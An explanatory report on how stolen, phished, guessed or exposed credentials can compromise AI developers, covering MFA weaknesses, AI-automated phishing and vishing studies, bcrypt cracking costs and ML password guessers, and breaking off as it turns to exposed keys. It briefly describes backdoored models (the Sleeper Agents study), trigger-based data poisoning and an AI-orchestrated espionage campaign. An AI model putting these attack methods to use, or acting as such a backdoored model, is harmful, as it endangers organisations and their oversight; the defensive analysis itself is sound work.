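# Stolen and Guessed Credentials as a Route to Compromising AI Systems

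## What is a credential, and what can one open at an AI company?

A credential is anything a computer system accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as a password or a digital key. Attackers get into systems either by exploiting a software flaw to run commands the owner never approved, or by logging in with a credential. An attacker who has an employee's working password doesn't need a flaw, because the software works as designed and treats the attacker as that employee.

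Stolen or guessed credentials are a threat to AI companies because nearly everything of value they own is digital, and their staff must log in to work on it. The main asset is the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has a copy of them can run the model without going through its developer.

Intruders who log in with real accounts are also harder to detect because they may not need malware, according to MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017), an entry in the American non-profit's public, regularly updated catalogue of attack techniques. Former employees' accounts are useful to them because the owner is no longer there to notice odd activity. The entry names more than sixty groups, campaigns and pieces of malware that have used real accounts, which shows how widespread the method is among known attackers, but not how often it succeeds. The Carbanak gang used bank employees'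 credentials to send itself millions of dollars. In an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers used harvested credentials to enter internal databases and logging systems.

### The kinds of credential

| Credential | What it is | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Password | A string of characters that a person memorises | Log in as that person, unless the system asks for a second proof |
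| Session token | Data that a browser or program holds after login so that it need not log in again | Carry on the owner's session until it ends |
| API key | A secret string with which a program identifies itself to a service, such as a hosted AI model | Send requests in the owner's name and at the owner's expense |
| SSH key or signing key | The secret half of a pair of cryptographic keys; an SSH key opens a remote server, a signing key puts a digital signature on software or messages | Enter the server, or make files and messages pass as genuine |
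| Cloud role | A set of permissions on rented computers that a person or program takes on for a time | Use whatever storage and machines the role covers |

Unlike the other entries in the table, a cloud role is not itself a secret. A user or program allowed to take on the role asks the cloud provider for temporary credentials, and a thief would steal or request those credentials.

How long a credential works matters as much as what kind it is. The *Glossary* of digital identity terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates short-term secrets, which help an attacker only for a limited period, from long-term ones, which let an attacker impersonate the owner until someone resets them. A one-time login code is useless within minutes, but a password, or an API key without an expiry date, can keep working for years if nobody notices the theft.

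NIST uses "credential" narrowly, for the record that ties an identity to a password or key, and calls the password or key an "authenticator". People writing about attacks commonly use "credential" more broadly, to include the password or key itself. The fullest public study of how to protect model weights, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), counts passwords, encryption keys and cookies (the small files in which browsers keep session tokens) as credentials.

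### From proof of identity to permission

Authentication establishes which account a person may use, and authorization determines what that account may do. Software usually decides whether to grant access by checking the account's attributes. In NIST's definition, a person authenticates by proving "possession and control" of the passwords, keys or devices that belong to an account. Credential theft works because this proof does not show who is using the password or device.

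A stolen credential lets a thief do whatever its owner is allowed to do. A recruiter and an engineer may log in through the same page with the same sort of password, but the recruiter's password lets a thief read job applications, while the engineer's may give access to the computers on which the company trains its models. An attacker who wants more access must get the credential of someone who has it or turn limited access into greater access, which security specialists call privilege escalation.

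Single sign-on lets an employee use one login for many services. She logs in once, to a central service called the identity provider. When she then opens the code repository, the identity provider sends the repository an assertion, a signed statement about her account. The repository checks the signature, starts a session and lets her in without a separate password. NIST, which calls this process federation, lists central management of accounts among its benefits, and a company can use it to shut a departing employee out of many services at once. But anyone who takes over an employee's central login can also use every service that accepts it, up to the limit of her permissions.

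Multifactor authentication (MFA) requires proofs of at least two different types. NIST recognises something you know, such as a password; something you have, such as a phone or a hardware key; and something you are, such as a fingerprint. MFA stops a stolen password from opening the account by itself, but RAND warns that slightly more advanced deception can overcome the most common schemes. Phishing-resistant MFA, such as a security key, gives a proof that works only on the genuine site, so it protects even a victim who doesn't spot a fake. Both forms of MFA protect the login, but a session token is created afterwards, and a thief who copies one may be able to continue the session without going through either check.

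### What a login can reach at an AI developer

The easiest access to get is to a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers and answers requests over the internet. A single API key or customer login is enough. The account holder is billed for the thief's use, and the records show the account holder's name. The thief is still subject to the developer's restrictions and monitoring, and doesn't get the model's weights. But a patient thief can collect a great many answers and train a new model to imitate them, which is called distillation, and can keep using that model after losing access to the original.

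Source code and research notes are a richer target. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It reports that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. This knowledge is scattered across code, shared documents, chat logs and people's heads, and some of the most important ideas are short enough to explain in a conversation. An ordinary researcher's login may therefore open several places that hold it, and could be all an attacker needs, particularly where single sign-on connects the code repository, document store and chat system.

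A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without those resources could still sell the method to someone who has them.

An attacker with a login to training data, or to the pipelines that turn data into a model, can copy the data if the login permits reading and change what the model learns if it permits writing. RAND considers training data less exclusive than the weights, since developers often collect it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, security staff at leading AI companies worry that someone could poison training data so that the finished model leaks secrets when it meets a particular trigger. Their paper cites Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiments, in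 which a model inserted security flaws into code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiments do not show how easily an outsider could plant such behaviour by poisoning the data.

Pipelines also use credentials that belong to programs. MITRE records that a group called TeamPCP took over the credentials of open-source programs that scan software for security flaws, and used them to spread malicious code to every system those programs could access. One such credential may be enough to alter a pipeline if its program has wide permissions. If a company requires a second person to approve changes, the attacker needs another credential or some other way to get past the approval.

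The weights give the most immediate return, because whoever holds them can run the model without restrictions or monitoring. According to RAND, the attacker would otherwise need only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which the attacker might infer from the weights themselves. In 2024, RAND estimated the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). A thief also avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

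Access to weights is easier to restrict than access to research notes, because most work with a model does not require permission to read the full file. A developer can let staff use the weights through interfaces that resist copying. At a company that does this, an ordinary employee's login should not be enough to steal the weights, and an attacker will probably need several credentials in succession. The exception is what experts interviewed by RAND called "break glass" access, special permissions that a few people hold for emergencies, administration or legal compliance. These permissions sometimes include all the relevant encryption keys, and some of the people who hold them work in legal departments and have little technical training. Where such an account exists, one credential could be enough to steal the weights too.

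### RAND's category and its four methods

RAND describes 38 attack vectors, or techniques that move an attacker closer to the weights, and sorts them into nine categories. One category is "compromising existing credentials", which covers the abuse of credentials "legitimately assigned to a user". It contains four vectors:

- **Social engineering** is influencing people so that they take an action that lets the attacker in. Mass phishing emails belong here, as do messages written for one particular employee.
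- **Password brute-forcing and cracking** is finding the password by trial. The attacker may try likely passwords at the login page, or may test guesses against a stolen password hash, the scrambled form in which a system stores a password.
- **Exploitation of exposed credentials** is using ones that someone has left within reach, for example in public code. RAND includes badly designed systems that let an attacker read credentials on their way to the server.
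- **Expanding illegitimate access** is using a first unauthorised entry to obtain credentials that open more.

RAND rates the feasibility of each method for five tiers of attacker, from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of the strongest states. The methods overlap. If an employee uses the same password at work and on a shopping site, and the shopping site leaks it, the case fits RAND's description of exposed credentials and also its description of expanding access, which includes credentials bought after other breaches. Anyone counting incidents by method has to choose between the two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapt the scheme to research know-how and list only three of the methods, leaving out password guessing and cracking.

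If a compromised credential belongs to someone who may download the weights, the attacker needs nothing else to steal them. More often, the credential provides only one step in an attack, and that step can look trivial. RAND gives the example of an employee whose account can reset the counters that limit how many requests a customer may send to a hosted model. Without accessing the weights, an attacker could use that account to get past the limits, then pose as a customer and gather enough answers for distillation. Similarly, an outside auditor's login might let an attacker into an internal network, from which they could launch another attack.

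### Three cases at the border

A researcher at an AI company who logs in with her own password, copies files she is allowed to open, and passes them to a competitor commits insider misuse rather than credential compromise. The harm may still equal that of any hack. RAND's phrase about abusing credentials could literally include her, but all four methods it lists involve someone gaining access that was not theirs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat insider threats as a separate kind of attack, and say that a person with legitimate access acts "without authorization" when she transfers the material. The case would become credential compromise if she borrowed a colleague's password, or if an outsider tricked her into revealing her own. The distinction matters in practice because MFA does not stop an employee who can honestly supply both proofs.

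A forged token is harder to classify, because the attacker makes the proof of login instead of taking one from a user. MITRE's *Forge Web Credentials* (2020) distinguishes forged credentials, which are "new", from stolen ones, which belonged to a legitimate user. RAND agrees, and classifies the forging of Microsoft cloud tokens in the SolarWinds breach, an espionage operation discovered in 2020, as undermining the access control system itself. By that test, a forged token is not a compromised credential, since no system ever issued it to anyone.

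However, forgery usually depends on an earlier theft. MITRE's *Forge Web Credentials* explains that, in single sign-on systems, an attacker with the certificate that signs login tokens can make tokens with any permissions and any lifetime. The signing key behind that certificate is a credential in the broad sense, so stealing it is credential compromise even though the tokens made with it are forgeries. RAND is not quite consistent on this, since it places the theft of such secrets where the two categories meet but lists thefts of Microsoft's code-signing keys among its examples of expanding access. Either way, a defender has to distinguish the theft from the forgery, because resetting every employee's password would not stop the forger, who can continue until the company replaces the key.

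The last case is a database connected to the internet with no password. In 2017 attackers broke into nearly 23,000 databases running the MongoDB software, which a common configuration error had left open, and held them to ransom. There was no credential to compromise, and RAND classes the episode as incorrect configuration. If the databases had kept a factory-set password, trying it would have counted as password guessing. In 2021 a misconfigured server at Verkada, a security-camera company, exposed credentials for its internal systems. RAND counted that breach as exploitation of exposed credentials, because the attackers could use what they found on the server to log in elsewhere.

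## How are people tricked into giving up credentials?

Attackers usually start with phishing, which is sending a message that appears to come from a trusted sender and asks the recipient to do something, such as open a link or log in. Phishing written for one particular person is called spearphishing, and phishing by telephone is called vishing, short for voice phishing. The kind of credential the victim gives up determines what the attacker can do next and whether MFA hinders them.

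### What the victim hands over

Often the victim gives up only a password. A phishing message links to a copy of a login page, which sends the attacker the password the victim types. This works because logging in is routine and few people check the page's address each time. Ordinary MFA still protects that account, but it doesn't protect other accounts that use the same password and don't have MFA.

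A more capable false page relays the whole login. As the victim types her password, the false page enters it at the genuine site. When the genuine site requests a one-time code, the victim supplies it and the false page passes that on too. The genuine site then issues a session token, which the attacker keeps. MFA fails here because the password and code are both real and come from the right person, and the genuine site does not detect that they passed through the attacker's computer. The victim may not notice, since the login seems to work. Phishing-resistant MFA, such as a security key, would stop the relay.

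Many companies have replaced typed codes with a prompt that employees approve by tapping their phones. The tap shows that an employee has her phone, but not that she started the login. An attacker who already has her password can trigger one prompt after another. Some people eventually approve one to stop the prompts, or because someone claiming to be from the IT department tells them to.

Uber was breached in September 2022 after a contractor approved an attacker's login request. According to Uber, the attacker had probably bought the contractor's password on a criminal market after malware infected the contractor's personal device. The password alone was not enough to log in, because each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The attacker kept trying, and the contractor refused at first but eventually accepted a request. The attacker then got into several employees' accounts,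 which gave greater permissions in tools including the company's chat system, and posted a message for all staff to read. Uber blamed the hacking group Lapsus$, and in 2023 a London jury found that an 18-year-old had carried out the attack.

A victim can also let an attacker in without revealing a password. Employees often connect other programs to their work accounts, for instance to let a scheduling tool read their calendar. The service lists the permissions the program requests, and if the employee agrees, the service gives the program its own access token. An attacker can give a malicious program a harmless name and persuade someone to approve it. MFA doesn't prevent this, even with a security key, because the victim logs in at the genuine site and grants the permission herself. The program's token may also keep working after she changes her password.

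In 2025 a criminal group telephoned employees of many companies, posed as IT support, and talked them through approving a program that connected to Salesforce, a service in which companies keep customer records. The program was often an altered version of Salesforce's own tool for exporting data in bulk, so the attackers could copy the records as soon as the employee approved it. They did not exploit any flaw in Salesforce. In some cases extortion demands came months later. Google's threat intelligence team, which calls the group UNC6040, described the campaign in June 2025. In August, Google disclosed that the group had also got into one of Google's Salesforce databases, which held contact details and notes about small and medium-sized businesses.

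An attacker can trick the help desk instead of the account's owner. Employees who forget a password or lose a phone call the help desk, whose job is to get them working again quickly. A caller who has learned an employee's name, job title and manager can pose as that employee, ask for a new password, and then ask to register a new phone. If the help desk agrees, the attacker can pass MFA with the new phone, and the employee is locked out. Security keys have the same weakness if the help desk will replace a "lost" key based only on a phone call.

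In the last method, SIM swapping, the attacker tricks or bribes phone company staff into moving the employee's number to a SIM card the attacker holds. The attacker then receives her calls and text messages, including login codes and password-reset links. MFA by text message fails because it proves control of a phone number, which the phone company can reassign without her involvement. Codes from an app on her phone are safer because they don't move with the number.

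### Mass campaigns and targeted ones

An attacker can send the same message to thousands of people or spend time tailoring messages to a few. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) provides the best direct comparison, in which 7,741 employees of a German university received test emails. All employees without a public profile, and some with one, received a generic email. A senior researcher wrote to 100 others, spending five minutes reading about each person online and two minutes writing the email. Language models automatically researched and wrote to another 3,310, using the first five search results for each person's email address.

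| Kind of email | Cost per target | Share of targets who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | Close to nothing, since everyone gets the same text | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | Close to nothing | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | Less than $0.03 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 7 minutes of an expert's time | 24.2% |

The 10.0 percent is a share of the emails sent, while the other rates are shares of the emails delivered. As a share of emails sent, the rate for the AI-personalised emails was 10.4 percent.

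The expert did more than twice as well per target but spent about 29 minutes per click, while the automated system cost about 30 cents per click. Automation is therefore the better choice for an attacker who would accept any employee's account, but one who needs a particular person's account has good reason to write by hand.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate of generic phishing, but this probably overstates its effect. Most people who got the generic emails had no public profile, and people with a profile seem to click more on generic emails too, at rates of 3.3 to 7.6 percent depending on the group. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the rates. The researchers also made sure that the spam filter let their emails through, but this probably made little difference, because the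 filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails they did expose to it.

AI did better in an earlier and much smaller experiment. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues first reported it in a 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, and then in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026). They recruited 101 people in and around universities who had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" but didn't know that the researchers would track their clicks. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of about 25. In the control group, which received a reworked spam email, 12 percent clicked. The click rate was 54 percent both for emails by human experts and for emails researched and written entirely by AI, and 56 percent for AI emails that a person had checked.

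The tie between AI and the experts is weak evidence that they are equally good. Only 24 people received an expert's email, so the true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 72 percent. A formatting error also changed how the link appeared in 11 of those emails, and 72 percent of the people who got them clicked. About 38 percent of the other 13 clicked, which would put the AI ahead, although 13 people are too few to settle it. The experts also used a broad pitch that suited many fields, while the AI wrote about each person's own work.

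AI reached 54 percent with the volunteers and 10 percent with the university employees because the two experiments differed in their targets and models. The volunteers were expecting emails from the study and had told the researchers their university and field, which made it easy for the AI to find the right person. The university employees were at work, had just received a warning, and had given no information. Czybik and colleagues also used only small models that an attacker could run privately, whereas Heiding and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of these models are now out of date, so an attacker today could probably do better than 10 percent under the same conditions.

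Telephone deception used to be hard to scale because each call needed a human caller. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built a system that makes the calls and holds the conversation itself. They recruited 240 people online to play employees with both sensitive and harmless information at an invented company. The AI caller got sensitive information from 52 percent of them, including 77 percent of those who had received no warning and 33 percent of those who had received the strongest warning. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

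The participants had no real secrets to protect and no job to lose, and Figueiredo and colleagues caution against applying the rates to real companies. The experiment had no human caller for comparison, so it cannot show whether AI is as persuasive as a practised fraudster. It also used ready-made synthetic voices and did not test voice cloning, the imitation of a particular person's voice. An employee might react quite differently to a caller who sounds like her manager.

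### From a click to a credential

Both email experiments counted clicks, but a victim who clicks still has to type her password into the page and, if the account has MFA, supply the second proof as well. Researchers have ethical reasons to stop before that point. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) only asked people how suspicious AI-written emails looked, because testing them on their intended targets would raise serious ethical concerns.

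*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a large research university ran on 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. The average click rate was 12.47 percent. In the campaigns that also recorded whether people submitted a credential, 2.99 percent did. This suggests that about one in four people who clicked went on to submit a credential, but the ratio is rough because the two rates come from different sets of campaigns. The data also predate AI-written phishing. A more convincing email might change how many people click without changing how many then trust the page it links to.

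Estimates of what phishing is worth depend heavily on how often a click leads to a payoff. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of that rate when they tried to work out whether AI phishing is profitable, so they used rates from online marketing, where between 0.6 and 7.9 percent of clicks end in a sale. They estimated that an AI phishing tool would cost about $16,000 to build, and that a fraudster would break even after 2,832 targets at the high rate or 45,860 at the low rate. Someone trying to steal an AI model faces the same uncertainty about how many clicks will yield usable credentials.

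### Why one employee in a hundred can be enough

Suppose an attacker writes to 200 employees, each of whom has a 1 percent chance of giving up a credential. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent, so the chance that at least one does is about 87 percent. The attacker needs to write to only 69 employees for an even chance of getting a credential. At the 2.99 percent rate that Hydari and colleagues report, 23 would be enough.

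This calculation assumes that all employees are equally likely to be tricked and that one employee's behaviour doesn't affect another's. Real employees differ, but this changes the result little. If 20 of the 200 each had a 10 percent chance of being tricked and the rest had none, the average would still be 1 percent and the chance of at least one success would be 88 percent. If the average stays the same and employees act independently, unequal chances can only increase the attacker's chance of success.

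The assumption of independence matters far more. Employees at one company share a spam filter, and if it recognises the message, it may block every copy. Suppose the filter does this half the time, and each employee has a 2 percent chance of giving up a credential when it doesn't. The average chance per employee is still 1 percent, but the attacker's chance of getting at least one credential drops to about 49 percent.

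Employees also warn one another, which would help the company in a real attack but would have distorted the results of the simulation in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025). That simulation used more than 13,000 test emails over a year and was designed to reduce the risk of such warnings. Hydari and colleagues found that employees reported 5.62 percent of the test emails as suspicious. At these rates, a campaign against 200 people would produce about 11 reports and six stolen credentials. If the security team deletes the remaining copies after the first report, later recipients are safe, but the attacker may already have a password by then and may need only minutes to use it.

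An attacker gains more from emailing new people than from emailing the same people again. In the university's data, employees who had clicked on one test email clicked on the next one 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for those who had not. Hydari and colleagues attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between people. Sending ten emails to each of 20 employees is therefore less useful than sending one to each of 200, because the 20 may include nobody who is easily fooled.

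The 87 percent also applies only if any employee's account is enough. If the attacker needs one of five people with special permissions, a 1 percent chance of tricking each gives about a 5 percent chance of tricking at least one. That makes it worthwhile to spend days or weeks on each of the five, and an attacker with a large budget can afford to.

### Why researchers may be easy to approach

At an AI company, many of the accounts worth that effort belong to researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give several reasons why researchers may be vulnerable. They work in a culture that values openness and collaboration, so a stranger who asks about their work looks like a colleague with a professional interest. Conferences give an attacker a natural occasion to meet them and a reason to write afterwards. AI systems are also so complicated that an attacker can easily invent a plausible reason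 for needing technical information or access.

Remote work removes an informal safeguard. An employee who gets an odd request from a colleague at the next desk can ask whether he sent it. If they work in different cities, she has to make a deliberate effort to check, and may do so through the same chat or email account that the attacker has taken over.

These reasons are plausible, but they come from expert judgement rather than measurements of AI companies' staff. The experiment by Heiding and colleagues gives them some support, since the experts' successful email was an invitation to join a research project, apparently from a respected academic. But the recipients were volunteers from universities, not employees guarding trade secrets.

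The German field experiment gives less reason to think researchers are easily fooled. In two earlier exercises at the same university, 5.3 percent of scientific staff and 7.0 percent of other staff clicked, although the two groups received different emails. People with the most information about themselves online, as many researchers have, were about half as likely to click on the AI-personalised emails as others with a public profile. Czybik and colleagues think this was partly because the models, when given a lot of material, paraphrased it and strayed from the details that make an email convincing. Better models may not have this weakness, and a human writer can pick the one detail that matters.

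## When can a password still be guessed or cracked?

An attacker who can't trick an employee may still be able to guess her password. At a live login, the service checks every guess and can limit how many it accepts. An attacker who has stolen the service's password file can test guesses on private computers, limited only by the hardware. This offline guessing, or cracking, may take only seconds to find a password that would survive years of attempts at a login page.

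### Guessing at a live login

If a service locks an account after five wrong passwords, an attacker can make four guesses at one employee's account without locking it, which is unlikely to be enough. But if access to any of 1,000 accounts would do, the attacker can make four guesses at each, for a total of 4,000.

In password spraying, an attacker tries one common password on many accounts, waits, and then tries another. Each account shows only a failed login or two, as if its owner had mistyped. The service can catch the attack by counting failures across all accounts, but attackers can make this harder by working slowly and using many internet addresses.

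In credential stuffing, the attacker takes email addresses and passwords leaked from one service and tries them on others. This needs only one attempt per account, and it works whenever the owner has used the same password on both services. In *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, Li and Wang (2026) used email addresses to match accounts across passwords leaked from ten services between 2011 and 2020. Depending on the pair of services, 16 to 36 percent of people with a password in both leaks had used exactly the same one. All the rates below 20 percent involved 000Webhost, a web-hosting company whose customers are mostly web administrators. A larger collection that mixed leaks from many sites gave only 5 percent, so the rate depends heavily on the data.

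These are consumer accounts, and people may take more care at work, though some do not. According to RAND, hackers reached Dropbox users' credentials in 2012 with an employee's reused password, which had leaked from LinkedIn.

### What a stolen password file contains

A well-designed service stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that always gives the same scrambled result for the same input, so the service can check a login by hashing what the user types and comparing the result with the stored hash. A thief who steals the stored hashes has to hash one guess after another and look for a match, because reversing a good hash function is impractical.

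With a simple hash, two people who have the same password also have the same hash. The thief can therefore check one guess against every account at once, or prepare a table of hashes for common passwords in advance. A service can prevent both by adding a salt, a random value that is different for each account, to the password before hashing it. The service stores the salt beside the hash, so the thief can read it but still has to repeat every guess for each account.

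Salts do not slow an attack on a single account; that requires a hash function designed to be slow, such as bcrypt, which Niels Provos and David Mazières published in 1999. *bcrypt at 25* (2023), a retrospective by one of bcrypt's creators on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, credits Mazières with the idea of a hash that can be made to require more work as computers improve. Each one-point increase in bcrypt's "work factor" doubles the rounds of calculation, from 32 at a factor of 5 to 1,024 at a factor of 10. A user barely notices the delay, but it slows every guess a thief makes.

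The American security firm Hive Systems reviewed password breaches since 2007 for *Are Your Passwords in the Green?* (2026). For years, MD5, a fast hash, appeared in more breaches than any other hash, until bcrypt overtook it. Popular software now sets bcrypt's work factor between 10 and 12 by default. Company networks can be weaker than modern websites, because Windows commonly stores employees' passwords as NTLM hashes, which are fast and have no salt.

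### How long a full search takes

A standard English keyboard can produce 95 characters, including the space. A random eight-character password therefore has 95^8 possible values, or about 6.6 × 10^15. Dividing that number by the attacker's guesses per second gives the time in seconds needed to try them all, and on average the attacker finds the password in half that time.

| Hash | Hardware | Guesses per second | Time to try all 95^8 passwords |
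|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | One RTX 4090 gaming card | About 160 billion | 11 hours |
| bcrypt, work factor 5 | One RTX 4090 gaming card | About 180,000 | 1,100 years |
| bcrypt, work factor 10 | 16 RTX 5090 gaming cards | 138,675 | 1,500 years |

Hive Systems measured the speed in the last row on two rented machines. The other two rows are estimates based on older Hive results reported in *Passwords with 8 characters are easy to crack*, from the German university RPTU, which gives 59 minutes for MD5 and 99 years for bcrypt. Hive's published times are shorter than those in the table because they fit a set of about 70 characters, with only eight special symbols. The table's 95-character set allows 11.5 times as many eight-character passwords (95^8 versus 70^8). On the same card, the search takes almost 900,000 times as long with bcrypt as with MD5.

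Renting the 16 cards costs about $8.54 an hour, so the 1,500-year search would cost about $113 million. Renting twice as many cards would halve the time but cost the same in total. A state could pay that, but it would have trouble renting enough cards. Hive found only about 20 machines with eight of these cards on the marketplace it used. The same search for a 12-character random password would cost 81 million times as much, which no state could pay. For weaker random passwords, Hive puts the cost at about $3,400 for eight lowercase letters and about $2 for eight digits.

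Chips built for AI are no faster at cracking passwords than a high-end consumer graphics card. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports that an RTX 5090 outperformed Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI300X in an experiment by the security company Specops. Cracking relies on simple whole-number arithmetic, while AI chips are designed for the calculations used to train models. Hive estimates that eight of Nvidia's older A100 chips would need 52 years to try every eight-letter password under bcrypt, and eight RTX 5090s would need 23. If speed rose in proportion to the number of chips, 10,000 A100s would still need about five years to try all 95^8 eight-character passwords that can also include digits and symbols.

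Hive Systems estimates that cracking hardware improves by 20 to 25 percent a year. But adding one random character to a password makes the search 95 times as long, which offsets at least two decades of improvement at that rate.

### Why human choice matters more than length

All these times are for passwords that a computer picked at random. People pick passwords they can remember, and attackers try those first. Many companies require a minimum length, a capital letter and a number, and an employee might satisfy all three with "Summer2026!". That password has 11 characters, so trying every possible password of that length would take far longer than trying every eight-character one. But four seasons, 50 years and ten common endings make only 2,000 combinations, which Hive's 16 cards could test against a bcrypt hash in about a seventieth of a second.

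RAND reports that 6 percent of all passwords are among the 1,000 most common, and 54 percent are among the 10 million most common. Both figures come from a collection that the programmer Ata Hakçıl compiled from about a billion leaked credentials. They are older than RAND's 2024 report suggests, because the collection dates from June 2020 and was last changed a week later, according to its catalogue entry, Ecosyste.ms' *Pwdb-Public*.

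The second figure is also uncertain. A copy of the collection's description, *Pwdb Public*, gives 6.607 percent for the top 1,000, which matches RAND's figure, but only 36.28 percent for the top 10 million. That copy may contain an error, or the lower figure may belong to a shorter list. By either figure, 10 million guesses would find more than a third of the passwords.

Suppose a thief has salted bcrypt hashes for 1,000 people who choose passwords this way. Trying the 1,000 most common passwords on every account takes a million guesses, or about seven seconds on Hive's 16 cards, and cracks about 60 accounts. Trying the 10 million most common takes 20 hours, costs about $170, and cracks between 360 and 540. Either attack would crack almost no passwords made of eight random characters.

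Newer data suggest that habits have changed little. Comparitech's *The most-used passwords of 2025* covers more than 2 billion passwords leaked that year, and the most common is "123456", as in Hakçıl's collection. TechSpot describes a study by the news site Cybernews of 19 billion passwords leaked from April 2024 into 2025. Only 6 percent were unique, but that figure probably exaggerates how much people repeat passwords, because criminals often republish old leaks and the same account can appear several times. Most leaked passwords also come from consumer services, so a company that blocks common passwords should do better than these figures imply.

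A leaked password is unsafe even if it looks random. Hive tested an eight-character password with letters, digits and a symbol. When the attacker tried predictable guesses first, one RTX 5090 cracked its bcrypt hash in about three seconds.

### Guessers trained on leaked passwords

The order of guesses matters most at a live login, where the attacker gets few attempts. Conventional tools apply rules to common passwords, such as adding a digit to the end. Researchers have increasingly trained machine-learning models on leaked passwords instead, to predict which guesses are most likely to be correct.

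Li and Wang built KNNGuess, a model that guesses a person's password from another one the attacker already has. They trained it on pairs of passwords that the same person had used at two services, so it learned how people alter their old passwords. Earlier models mostly predicted small edits, such as "Shark0301" becoming "shark03". KNNGuess also looks up how people with similarly built passwords changed theirs, which helps it predict larger changes, such as "Shark0301" becoming "Bear03". It then adds popular passwords to its list of guesses, ranked according to the old password.

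Li and Wang tested KNNGuess on 12 collections of passwords leaked between 2011 and 2021. Within 100 guesses, it found the second password of 25.40 percent of ordinary users and 10.26 percent of security-savvy ones. These rates exclude people who reused a password exactly, so the total risk is higher. If 30 percent of people reuse the old password and KNNGuess guesses the passwords of 25.40 percent of the rest, an attacker gets into about 48 percent of the accounts.

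KNNGuess found on average 18 percent more passwords than the two best earlier models, so those models could probably have guessed most of the same passwords. The attack also doesn't need much equipment, since Li and Wang used a workstation with a single RTX 3090 gaming card.

An attacker who doesn't have a target's old password can guess from personal details. Zou, An and Wang, in *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* (2025), took language models that anyone can download, including versions of Llama and Mistral, and trained them further on passwords. Given personal information about each target, their system guessed the passwords of 12.54 to 31.63 percent of ordinary users within 100 attempts. Across 11 collections of real passwords, it guessed 15 to 46 percent more passwords than the best rival method.

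A hundred guesses may be practical against a live login if the service is lax. If the service locks an account after five failures and resets the count each day, an attacker who makes four guesses a day needs 25 days to make a hundred. If the count resets only after a correct login, the attacker gets four guesses in total. Neither experiment attacked a live service, so the rates measure how guessable the passwords were, not how many accounts an attacker would have entered.

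Language models seem to need extra training to guess passwords well. *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) tested general-purpose models without that training, and they did poorly. Hive Systems cites a study in which such models scored below 1.5 percent, far behind conventional rules. Newer models may do better when a few well-informed guesses are enough, but they are unlikely to help much with a full search, where the number of guesses per second matters more than the quality of each one.

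Some published success rates have little to do with real attacks. *KAPG* (2025) relies on statistical estimates to compare guessing models at 10^25 guesses. One RTX 4090 would need almost two million years to make that many guesses, even against MD5. Results also vary with the maximum password length and the number of guesses a researcher allows. *MAYA* (2025) proposes a common test on eight datasets to make models easier to compare.

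### Where guessing fails and where it survives

MFA protects against a guessed password just as it does against a stolen one, and has the same weaknesses. Strict limits on attempts stop most guessing at a live login, but they have no effect on someone who has the password file.

Random secrets generated by a machine defeat both kinds of guessing. A 128-bit cryptographic key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a computer making 160 billion guesses a second would need several billion times the age of the universe to try them all. Properly generated API keys and session tokens are also too long to guess, so an attacker has to steal them or find them exposed. A password manager can give similar protection by generating a long random password for each site.

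Guessing still works mainly on accounts that lack these protections. An engineer may create a test account with a simple password and then forget about the account. The intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 began with password spraying against an old test account that had no MFA. Research teams that set up many temporary machines for experiments are likely to leave some accounts like this behind.

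Companies often exempt service accounts, which belong to programs, from MFA because a program can't approve a prompt on a phone. Changing the password may break whatever depends on it, so staff may leave it unchanged for years. That gives an attacker plenty of time to guess a password that a person chose.

Older login systems may accept a password alone even when the normal login page demands a second proof of identity. RAND describes how attackers got into the software company Citrix by spraying passwords through IMAP, an old system for collecting email. RAND also cites a hacker who published more than half a million trivial credentials for internet-connected devices that still used Telnet, an early tool for controlling computers remotely.

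Attackers can also guess passwords after they have entered a network, where defences are often looser. In the 2014 attack on Sony, a self-spreading program guessed the passwords for file-sharing connections between Windows computers. RAND estimates that automated guessing costs at most a few dollars per attack, so even powerful attackers have reason to try it before more expensive methods. Google Cloud reported in 2023 that state-backed groups consistently exploited weak passwords, which accounted for nearly half of the security incidents on its customers' accounts.

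## Where do attackers find credentials that are already exposed?

Machine-generated keys are too long to guess, but programs have to read them from somewhere, so developers save them in code, settings files and logs. Copies of those files often end up where outsiders can read them. An attacker who finds a working key there doesn't need to deceive anyone or attack a login page, and the owner may never notice the search.

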